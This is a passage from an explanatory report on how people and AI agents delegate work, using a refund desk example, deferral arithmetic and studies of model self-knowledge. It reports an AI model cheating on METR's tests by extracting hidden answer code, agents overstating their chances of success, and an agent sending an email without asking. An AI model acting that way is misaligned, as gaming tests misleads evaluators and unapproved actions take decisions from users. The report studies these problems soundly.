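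Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Counting those attempts as successes would credit the model with work it had not done. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up.

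Partly because of such problems, no single number now summarises what the newest models can do. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR's November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

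Even a precise benchmark score would not measure how often an agent succeeds at the delegator's own work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check. At work, one task often depends on another, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of fast AI progress, but his argument is consistent with Lee's explanation.

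The length of a task may also have little to do with why an agent fails at it. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may still fail at a refund claim that takes a clerk only a few minutes, because the photograph is blurred or the refund policy is ambiguous.

### Scores for each type of task

Breaking general scores down by type of task can make them more useful. In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes doing this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Gu sorts the prompts into 30 groups by meaning. Within each group, a model's share of wins is its "capability profile", and the share of ties is used as a warning that the task may need more care.

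When a user makes a request, the proposed system shows how it has classified the task and lets the user correct the classification. It then chooses the model with the highest win rate for that type of task. If ties are common for that type, the system adds a safeguard, such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model audit the answer. It shows the user the reasons for its choice and keeps a log in case something goes wrong.

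Gu tested whether task types helped predict the results of comparisons. Adding them raised accuracy from 54.1% to 54.8%. In a second test, which predicted a prompt's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10, adding them reduced the average squared error from 2.567 to 2.463, or about 4%. Both gains are small. The first test also treated task type and model identity as separate factors, so it could not directly capture whether a particular model is unusually good at a particular type of task, which is what the profiles are meant to show.

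Gu did not test the cues on users, so it is unknown whether they would help people delegate better. A win means only that someone preferred the answer, and people may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A tie may mean that both answers were excellent or that both were useless. The refund desk could apply the same idea to better data by using checked claims to calculate separate success rates for missing parcels and damaged goods.

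### How many trials are enough

A trial on the delegator's own tasks avoids most of the problems with benchmarks, provided it is large enough. Suppose the supervisor gives the agent *n* past claims for which the right decision is known, and the agent gets them all right. If its true success rate is *p* and the claims are independent, the probability of this is *p*^*n*. The supervisor wants a run so long that an agent at the 75% bar would complete it at most 5% of the time. Solving 0.75^*n* = 0.05 gives

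*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.75 ≈ 10.4,

so the supervisor needs 11 claims without a failure. The same calculation gives 26 for the 89% bar, and 299 to support a claim of 99%.

The 5% is the chance that an agent with a success rate of exactly 75% passes by luck. It differs from the chance that a passing agent is below the bar, which also depends on how many poor agents the supervisor tests. If the supervisor tests 20 agents that are each right 75% of the time, there is a 58% chance that at least one gets all 11 claims right.

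Requiring a perfect run also rejects many good agents. The desk's agent, which is right 90% of the time, has only a 31% chance of getting 11 claims in a row right. A larger trial that allows a few failures passes good agents more often without making it easier for poor ones to pass. In all the trials below, an agent at the 75% bar has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Claims in the trial | Failures allowed | Chance that a 90% agent passes |
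|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 31% |
| 18 | 1 | 45% |
| 23 | 2 | 59% |
| 40 | 5 | 79% |

Before testing starts, the supervisor has to choose how many tasks the test will include and how many failures to allow. Someone who keeps testing until the agent happens to get 11 tasks right in a row will eventually approve almost any agent.

Suppose a clerk decides each claim separately to provide the right answer, at $3 a claim, and the agent costs another $0.20. A trial of 11 claims would then cost about $35, and one of 299 would cost about $957. But clerks get 2% of claims wrong, so they would make about six mistakes across 299 claims, and the agent would be marked wrong wherever it correctly disagreed with them. The desk therefore can't show that an agent is 99% accurate by comparing it with clerks who are 98% accurate. It would need a better standard, such as two clerks deciding each claim and discussing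 any disagreement.

### Why a clean trial can still mislead

The arithmetic holds only if the trial claims resemble the ones the agent will later handle. If all 11 trial claims are for missing parcels, 96% of which the desk's agent gets right, it has a 64% chance of getting every one right. If they are all for damaged goods, where it gets 72% right, the chance is under 3%. A supervisor who tests the agent only on missing parcels has no evidence about damaged goods. Picking claims at random from the actual queue makes the trial representative of the desk's work as a whole, but a decision about damaged goods alone needs a separate trial.

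The claims must also be independent. Eleven claims from one customer, or about one lost delivery van, may all depend on the same fact. If they do, getting them all right is closer to one success than to eleven.

A trial tests one version of an agent with one set of instructions and tools. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the old result no longer applies. Even a model that is better on average may be worse at handling some of the desk's claims. Such replacements can happen often; Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The desk also needs a new trial if the refund policy changes or the agent gets a new connection to the order database.

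Many firms have seen AI agents pass internal tests and then fail. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 people at businesses. Among those whose organisations test before deployment, 61% said that in the previous 12 months an AI agent or feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that reached customers (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In an earlier VentureBeat survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, the figure was 50%. The respondents were separate groups of volunteers, so the rise may not reflect a real change.

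The 61% is also not the rate at which tested agents fail, which could be much lower. A firm that released 18 AI features in a year, each with a 5% chance of such a failure, would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one. The survey does show that passing an internal test often isn't enough, but not whether the tests were too small, too easy or out of date.

### Records of completed work

A record of real work covers unusual cases that a trial tends to miss, and it can be much larger than a trial. If the desk checks a random 1,000 of the agent's decisions and finds 900 correct, the agent's true accuracy is probably within two percentage points of 90%. About 250 of those decisions would be on claims for damaged goods, enough to estimate the agent's accuracy on such claims to within about six points.

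However, a record's accuracy depends on how well the agent's work is checked. The desk's reviewer catches 80% of the agent's failures, so a record based on the review would show a failure rate of 8% instead of the actual 10%. Without review, the desk would learn of failures mainly from complaints. Customers whose valid claims the agent refused might complain, but those it paid by mistake would probably keep quiet, so the agent would look stricter than it is.

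Counting finished tasks is an even worse measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A manager who looked only at output would have missed most of these problems.

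An agent's good record may also depend heavily on the person instructing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. Claude also judged whether the session had succeeded, and a "verified" success required hard evidence such as passing tests.

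| | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed without any code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions that were similar in kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and user occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

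Experts also got the agent to do more on its own. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Overall, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Anthropic sells the product it was studying. The study's design may also exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude based its expertise ratings partly on what users asked it to verify, and passing tests counted towards verified success. A user who asked for tests could therefore score higher on both measures without getting better work. Claude also considered who corrected whom when rating expertise, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look less expert. Anthropic did not know whether anyone went on to use the code.

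Still, the recovery figures suggest that a delegator should be careful about applying one person's results to another. If the refund desk's most experienced clerk runs the trial, rewording instructions when the agent gets confused and noticing when it misreads a policy, the trial measures how well the agent does with that clerk's help. A new clerk may succeed less often with the same agent, and the supervisor can find out only by including new clerks in the trial.

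## How an agent judges itself and the people it works with

The refund desk pays a reviewer to read every decision because nobody knows in advance which ones the agent got wrong. If the agent could pick out its doubtful cases, it could pass those to a clerk and settle the rest without review. The agent would then be delegating too, and would have to judge both itself and the clerk.

### The deferral rule

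A deferral rule determines which cases an agent keeps and which it passes to a person. The basic rule is to pass a case on when the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, the person is wrong with probability *q*, a wrong decision costs *L*, and asking the person costs *c*. The agent should pass the case on when

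(1 − *p*)·*L* > *q*·*L* + *c*.

At the refund desk, a wrong decision costs $50, and having a clerk decide a claim costs $4.00 in total. The agent should therefore keep a case only when it is at least 92% likely to be right. The desk's earlier threshold was 75% because a reviewer caught most of the agent's failures, whereas here nobody checks the cases the agent keeps. The 92% threshold would fall to 68% if a mistake cost $10 and rise to 97.4% if a mistake cost $500.

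An overconfident agent can follow this rule and still lose money. If it claims to be 95% sure of its decisions, it expects to lose $2.50 on each, so it keeps them all. If it is right only 70% of the time, each decision costs $15 on average, which is $11 more than the $4 a clerk would have cost. Underconfidence is cheaper. An agent that is right 96% of the time but claims 85% gives the clerk cases it could have settled for an average of $2, which wastes $2 a case.

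For one kind of claim and an average clerk, the supervisor can work out the rule by hand. When cases vary a lot, a program can learn the rule from past cases, a method machine-learning researchers call learning to defer. Each past case must include the right decision, the agent's decision and the person's decision. The program uses these to estimate how likely the agent and the person each are to be right about a new case, then compares the expected losses from letting each decide. Developers can also train the agent and the rule together, so that the agent improves most on the cases it will keep.

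Data on the person's decisions is often missing. A firm may know that its clerks get 2% of claims wrong overall, but the rule depends on the error rate of this clerk on this kind of claim. Suppose a clerk also gets 2% wrong overall, but 1% of missing-parcel claims and 5% of damaged-goods claims. The agent's bar should then be 93% for missing parcels and 89% for damaged goods. Estimating such rates takes a lot of checking. After 100 checked decisions on damaged goods, the estimate of the clerk's 5% error rate would still be uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and so would the bar.

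Using the rule also makes its records less complete. Once the agent keeps the claims it is confident about, no clerk decides them, so the firm can't tell whether a clerk would have done better. The supervisor can fix this by sending a small random share of claims to both the agent and a clerk.

Guggenberger and colleagues found the same gap when they interviewed 13 experts about AI systems that delegate to people. Research on such systems has mostly looked at how well a system estimates its own accuracy, but several of the experts said a system also needs information about the person's strengths and weaknesses, current workload and availability.

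### What self-knowledge is worth

An agent's confidence can be too high or too low overall, or it can fail to separate the cases the agent will get right from those it will get wrong. The refund desk shows how much each problem matters, because its agent is right on 96% of missing-parcel claims but only 72% of damaged-goods claims. Suppose nobody reviews the agent's decisions, a clerk costs $4.00 on any claim, and the agent spends its usual $0.20 on each claim before deciding whether to keep it.

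| What the agent's confidence reflects | What it passes on | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it claims 95% on every case | Nothing | $5.20 |
| Its overall success rate of 90% | Everything | $4.20 |
| Its success rate on each type of claim | Damaged goods | $2.70 |
| Exactly which decisions are wrong | The 10% it would get wrong | $0.60 |

Correcting the general level stops the agent from losing more money than the clerks would, but makes it useless, because it then passes every claim on to the clerks. The larger savings come from telling cases apart. The supervisor could save the $2.70 by sorting claims by type, even if the agent knew nothing about its own ability. To save more than that, the agent has to recognise the individual claims it is likely to get wrong.

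### Do language models know when they will fail?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except in the Claude family.

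In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and solved the task, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw the results of their earlier attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and kept earning almost nothing.

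The models that improved had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. They profited mainly because they became more selective, which put their limited self-knowledge to use. All the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that an agent may apply the deferral rule properly and fail only because its probability estimate is wrong.

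Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have started work. They ran ten models on 499 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every action. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

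Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger errors on harder work. They had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then gave the finished work to a second agent built on the same model and asked that agent how likely the work was to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
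| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The second agents were also poor at telling successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before work started scored slightly higher for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the differences could be due to chance.

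Seeing a plausible solution may have made the agents less critical. For one coding task in the web browser qutebrowser, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success. It correctly identified the main risk, which was that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. Another agent, which had seen the proposed code, judged that the logic seemed sound and estimated an 82% chance, but the code failed.

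Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced the overconfidence. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the cost of each check rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new wording lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad work. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the gap further, to 0.01. But this kind of correction only adjusts the overall level of the estimates. They would mostly sit near 35%, which is accurate on average but of little use for deciding which tasks to pass on.

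These tests cover programming almost exclusively, and the newest models in them came out around the end of 2025. Current models are much more capable, but greater capability has not reliably improved self-knowledge. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) likewise found that models were generally bad at predicting features of their own answers, such as whether they would find a question difficult, and that larger models were not consistently better.

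An agent with good estimates still has to act on them. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when only judging whether an action needed approval.

### Training an agent to state its chances

Developers can also train the self-assessment directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of a task, and then scored each statement against whether the task eventually succeeded. If the stated confidence is *c*, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main version of the score is

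1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

Under this formula, known as the Brier score, an agent gets its highest average score by stating its true probability of success. An agent with a true 70% chance of success scores 0.79 on average if it states 70%, but about 0.73 if it states 95%. Training a model to maximise this score therefore does not reward exaggeration.

Hathidara first trained the model on recordings from two text-based game environments and a simulated online shop. Before training, the model's confidence was close to useless, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. Training raised this to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of the gain reflects task length, because tasks that have gone on for a long time are more likely to fail. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output beat the trained model in both game environments. After Hathidara adjusted for those two factors, the trained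 model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained one.

During live play in one of the game environments, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model did not become worse at the tasks. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was less good at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. The first ability is more useful for deferral, because handing over a task before starting it wastes the least work. But this was a small model in simple environments, and Hathidara trained each live version only once.

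Training of this kind may not carry over to unfamiliar work. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained models that interpret images to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task that were not in the training. The models learned how accurate they were in general, but not which kinds of task were hard for them. When the researchers compared pairs of tasks, the models were right about which was harder in only 39% to 63% of cases, which is around chance. Similarly, an agent at the refund desk might learn that it is right 90% of the time and still not know that it does worse on damaged goods.

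*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses the deferral rule mathematically for a weaker model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The weaker model updates its estimate of its own success as it works, and defers when the expected benefit is high enough. The paper gives a limit on how much worse the rule can do than the best possible choices, which depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. In simulations, the rule worked as predicted, and failed when the simulated estimates were badly calibrated. It is not yet known whether the signals from real language models are good enough for the rule to work.

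### People delegating to AI, and AI delegating to people

People also have to judge their own ability when they decide what to delegate. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people delegating to an AI with an AI delegating to people on the same task. Participants recruited online chose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. The AI was an image classifier that gave each label a score, which can be read as the probability that the label is right.

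The researchers randomly divided 449 people into three groups. One group classified all 100 photographs. People in the second group could hand any photograph to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer. The third group was for testing delegation from the AI to people, but its members also classified all 100 photographs and never received a request from the AI. The researchers calculated the joint result afterwards by replacing the AI's answer with the participant's wherever the AI's score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

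| Who did the work | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did worse than if they had given the AI every photograph. When the AI delegated, it did better than either party alone and came close to the highest possible accuracy. That limit was 89.9%, the average share of photographs on which at least one of the two was right. Delegating to the participant would have made the AI less accurate for only three of the 146 participants.

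Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 453 people, to find out why people delegated badly. This time participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Without advice, they delegated 13% of the photographs and reached 74.8% accuracy. When the researchers advised them to delegate everything they rated below 4, they delegated 34%, but accuracy rose only to 76.7%. When the researchers applied the rule automatically, accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

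Fügener and colleagues attribute this to people's lack of "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know. Among the easier photographs, participants felt more certain about the ones people usually got right. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, certainty had no clear relation to accuracy, so participants were in effect choosing at random which of the hard ones to delegate. They didn't seem to dislike using the AI, since they delegated far more once somebody suggested a rule. In a later experiment, telling participants after each photograph whether they and the AI had been right made no detectable difference.

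Poor self-knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation, because participants' ratings did contain useful information. Among the photographs they kept, they were right on 87% of those they rated 4, but only 43% of those they rated 1. Even without knowing themselves better, they could have delegated many more of the doubtful ones, so part of the problem was that they had no good rule for when to delegate. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may also have overstated their certainty in the automatic version to stop the system from taking photographs away from them.

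The 87% figure also treats people's time as free. The participants classified every photograph, so the figure doesn't show how well they would have done if the AI had sent them only the hard ones. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, the peer-reviewed version of the research by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, keeps the main conclusion that joint performance improved only when the AI delegated.

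A delegator, human or AI, needs to be able to tell reliably which cases it will get wrong. The image classifier in these experiments delegated well because its confidence was accurate: its scores implied that it would get 76.9% of the photographs right, and it got 77%. A language model that predicts success on 77% of tasks but succeeds on 22% is in a worse position to delegate than the participants were. Guggenberger and colleagues argue from the experiments that AI systems seem better suited than people to decide who does what. That conclusion is too broad, because the evidence so far shows this ability in some specialised classifiers but not in general-purpose agents.

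The software that refers doubtful mammograms to a radiologist is also a specialised classifier. Guggenberger and colleagues report that the software and a radiologist together missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than either alone, and reduced the radiologist's workload.

### When many cars ask at once

The deferral rule as stated assumes that asking is always the same burden. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a confirmation check before proceeding, according to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). People on a "fleet response" team answer the cars' questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness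 During Crises* (2025).

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Each request may have been reasonable on its own, but the cars became uncertain at the same moment for the same reason, and each one's question made the others wait longer. The refund desk could have the same problem. Suppose its clerks can decide 10 claims an hour between them, and the agent normally passes on eight. If the courier's tracking system goes down and the agent starts passing on 30 an hour, 60 claims will be waiting after three hours, and the last of them will wait another six. Someone looking only at the average number of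 requests per day would not see this risk.

The cost of asking should therefore include delay. If waiting adds $6 per claim, asking a person costs $10 in total, and the agent should handle a claim itself if it is at least 80% likely to get it right. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this problem for several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. Whether an agent should ask or keep searching for the answer depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents need. An agent with a lot of other work may have reason to ask sooner, probably because it can do that work while it waits.

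Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution when the service was new and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. The change makes sense if knowing about an outage improves the cars' decisions. If it only makes them request confirmation less often, it reduces delays but leaves mistakes unchecked. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the waiting times, so outsiders can't judge how much more capacity it needed.

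A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately can't easily work out that order. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, a car could get its answer and still be stuck behind another one.

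### Software that hands out the work

Unlike Waymo's cars, which request help with their own journeys, Uber's software assigns whole jobs to people. In *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen (2025) studied Uber's patents and interviewed drivers and passengers. They found that many algorithms together appraise drivers, distribute trips and coordinate the work, rather than a single program delegating to a single driver. These algorithms depend on information from many people. For example, a passenger's rating contributes to an appraisal that may affect the driver's later work.

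Stelmaszak and colleagues conclude that such software is less independent of people than recent theories suggest. This also makes a bad appraisal harder for a driver to challenge, because it may not have come from any single person or program. However, patents describe what a company might do, so they are weaker evidence of how it actually assigns trips.

Principal-agent theory in economics studies delegation between parties with different information and interests. It helps identify what can go wrong when people and AI agents delegate to each other. The theory distinguishes hidden information, where a delegator can't tell beforehand how able a delegate is, from hidden action, where a delegate does something the delegator doesn't want and can't easily see. Guggenberger and colleagues find both problems when an AI system delegates to people, but with some differences.

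The system may have no information about whether a clerk is tired or has seen the same forged receipt before, and the clerk may not know why the system sent them a case. People can usually guess at a human manager's reasons, but they have much less evidence for guessing why software did something. A clerk who can't see why a case arrived may also struggle to tell when the system is malfunctioning and its instructions are best ignored.

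Hidden action can include quiet resistance. Some of the experts expected people who fear replacement to ignore the system's instructions, or even to give it false feedback so that it performs worse. One thought that people worry less about the consequences of refusing a task from an AI than from a human boss. False feedback would be especially damaging to a deferral rule, because the rule learns from people's decisions. A clerk who deliberately handled damaged goods badly would teach the agent to stop sending the clerk those cases.

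The experts suggested remedies such as financial incentives, more attractive follow-up tasks and a minimum amount of work per day. Several thought that people follow an AI system's instructions because they have seen it perform well, and that detailed explanations can put people off. Some considered not telling people that their instructions came from an AI, or letting them feel in control when they weren't. That might reduce resistance for a while, but it would deprive people of the information they need to question a bad instruction. These are opinions about how workers would behave, and four of the 13 experts had co-founded technology companies.

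### The objection from workers' welfare

A system can divide work efficiently and still make it worse for the people who do it. The deferral rule counts the firm's losses and the price of a clerk's time, but it counts stress, boredom or loss of control only if they affect the clerk's accuracy or pay. Tomašev and colleagues mention stress and health risks in ride-hailing and logistics, which suggests that this omission matters.

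Fügener and colleagues are more hopeful. They imagine the AI as an assistant that removes routine work and leaves people with interesting problems. This may suit a radiologist, who would have fewer straightforward scans to read and more time for difficult ones. At the refund desk, the difficult cases might involve angry customers and blurred photographs of damaged goods. A clerk who used to settle three easy parcel claims for every damaged-goods claim would now handle only damaged goods, and might find the day much more tiring.

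The clerk's error rate would also rise, even if her work were as good as before. Suppose she gets 1% of parcel claims and 5% of damaged-goods claims wrong. Her error rate on the old mixture was 2%, but it rises to 5% once the agent passes on only damaged goods. A manager who compared the two figures might blame her for the change. If the harder claims also wear her out and her error rate rises to 10%, each claim she decides costs the firm $8 instead of $5.50, so ignoring her welfare costs the firm money too.

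The desk could limit the harm by leaving some easy claims with the clerks, capping the number of hard ones per day, and judging each clerk against others who handle the same kind of claim. Leaving easy claims with the clerks raises costs a little, since the agent could handle them more cheaply. A firm could also add a charge for clerks' welfare to the cost of asking. The clerks should have a say in how large that charge is, because a firm setting it alone has a reason to set it too low.

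## Setting the limits of the delegate's authority

An agent told to defer when it is unsure will defer too rarely if it is overconfident. The delegator therefore also needs limits that apply however confident the agent is. Some of these can be written instructions, but others have to be technical barriers, because an agent can misread or ignore instructions.

### The delegation agreement

A delegation agreement sets out what the delegate may do and when it must stop. It is worth writing down even for a capable delegate because of a problem that Tomašev and colleagues call an "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in experience or rank so wide that it impedes communication. The senior party assumes knowledge that the junior party lacks and gives a vague instruction, which the junior party hesitates to question. An AI agent that tends to go along with its user may hesitate too.

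A usable agreement has eight terms. For missing-parcel claims at the refund desk, they might be:

| Term | Refund desk |
|---|---|
| Goal and test of completion | Settle missing-parcel claims under the refund policy. A claim is complete when the file holds the order, the courier's record and the reason for the decision, and the customer has an answer. |
| What the agent decides alone | Claims of up to $20, and requests to customers for missing details. |
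| What needs approval | Claims over $20, a second claim from the same customer within 90 days, and anything this agreement doesn't mention. |
| What is forbidden | Deciding damaged-goods claims, changing a customer's bank details, and using any login or key that the supervisor did not issue for this job. |
| Budget | Ten minutes and $1 of computing per claim, and $400 a day in refunds without approval. |
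| When to report | A list of all decisions every evening, and suspected fraud at once. |
| When to stop | When courier tracking is down, a system refuses a login, or the day's refunds reach $400. Leave open claims as they are and send one message. |
| Who takes over | The senior clerk on shift, who receives the evidence gathered so far. If nobody is on shift, the claims wait. |

The test of completion is needed because an agent told only to clear the queue could do so by refusing every claim. The catch-all under "what needs approval" is needed because no list of prohibitions is complete. A clerk can approve an unusual claim, but only the supervisor can lift a prohibition, by changing the agreement. Under the stopping rule, the agent sends one message so that a tracking failure doesn't overwhelm the clerks with separate questions, as happened to Waymo's staff during the power cut.

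The $20 limit comes from the desk's own costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs the firm about the amount claimed, *a*. The agent gets 4% of missing-parcel claims wrong, so a claim it settles alone costs an average of

$0.20 + 0.04*a*.

With the fifty-cent review, which catches 80% of the failures and sends them to a clerk, the average is about

$0.80 + 0.009*a*.

Review is cheaper for claims above about $19, which the supervisor rounds to a $20 limit. A customer who discovered the limit could claim $19 every week, so repeat claims need approval whatever their size. The daily cap limits the damage if the agent fails in an unexpected way, because the agent has to stop after 20 bad payments of $20.

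### Choosing a level of autonomy

The agreement gives the agent more freedom over some actions than others. Researchers have long described such differences as levels. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

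Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the refund agent could collect courier records without asking anyone but still need a person's approval to pay. The researchers advised designers to consider first how a level of automation would affect the person, including workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation was and what the consequences of its errors would be.

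*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| User's role | Division of work | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | A clerk asks for a tracking record |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together | A clerk and the agent split up a complicated claim |
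| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks how strictly to read the refund policy, then settles the claim |
| Approver | The agent asks only about risky or specified actions, or when it gets stuck | The agent asks before paying more than $20 |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it and shut it off | The agent pays every claim, and the supervisor has a stop button |

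The older scale is easiest to apply to a single decision, while the newer one suits agents that plan long jobs, where the user may see only the last of twenty steps. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can give a very able agent little freedom. A developer can also give a less able agent a lot of freedom, which is more dangerous.

More autonomy saves the user's attention but removes chances to catch mistakes. Dropping the review costs more than it saves on the refund desk's original mix of claims, but it saves money on small missing-parcel claims. A single level of autonomy for the whole agent would therefore be wrong for some of its work.

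The right limits can also change with conditions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed checkpoints for stable work and escalation as needed when uncertainty is higher. A claims desk that normally checks only large claims might want to check every claim in the week a courier goes bankrupt.

### Delegation regret

People can dislike what an agent did even when it did the job well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret": the user understands the action and thinks it was done competently, but would not have authorised the agent to take it without asking first. They distinguish this from disappointment at a wrong result and from "automation surprise", the confusion people feel when automation does something correct but unexpected, as pilots have with cockpit automation.

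Twenty students each completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and described what had seemed most confusing or risky. The averages on three of the scales were:

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
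|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the email significantly more than any other task, and they trusted the agent with it significantly less than with any other task except the schedule. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Eight were also taken aback that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them.

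The evidence that they regretted a *good* result is weaker. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality. The researchers also did not ask for a direct rating of regret, but inferred it from the comments and the wish for approval.

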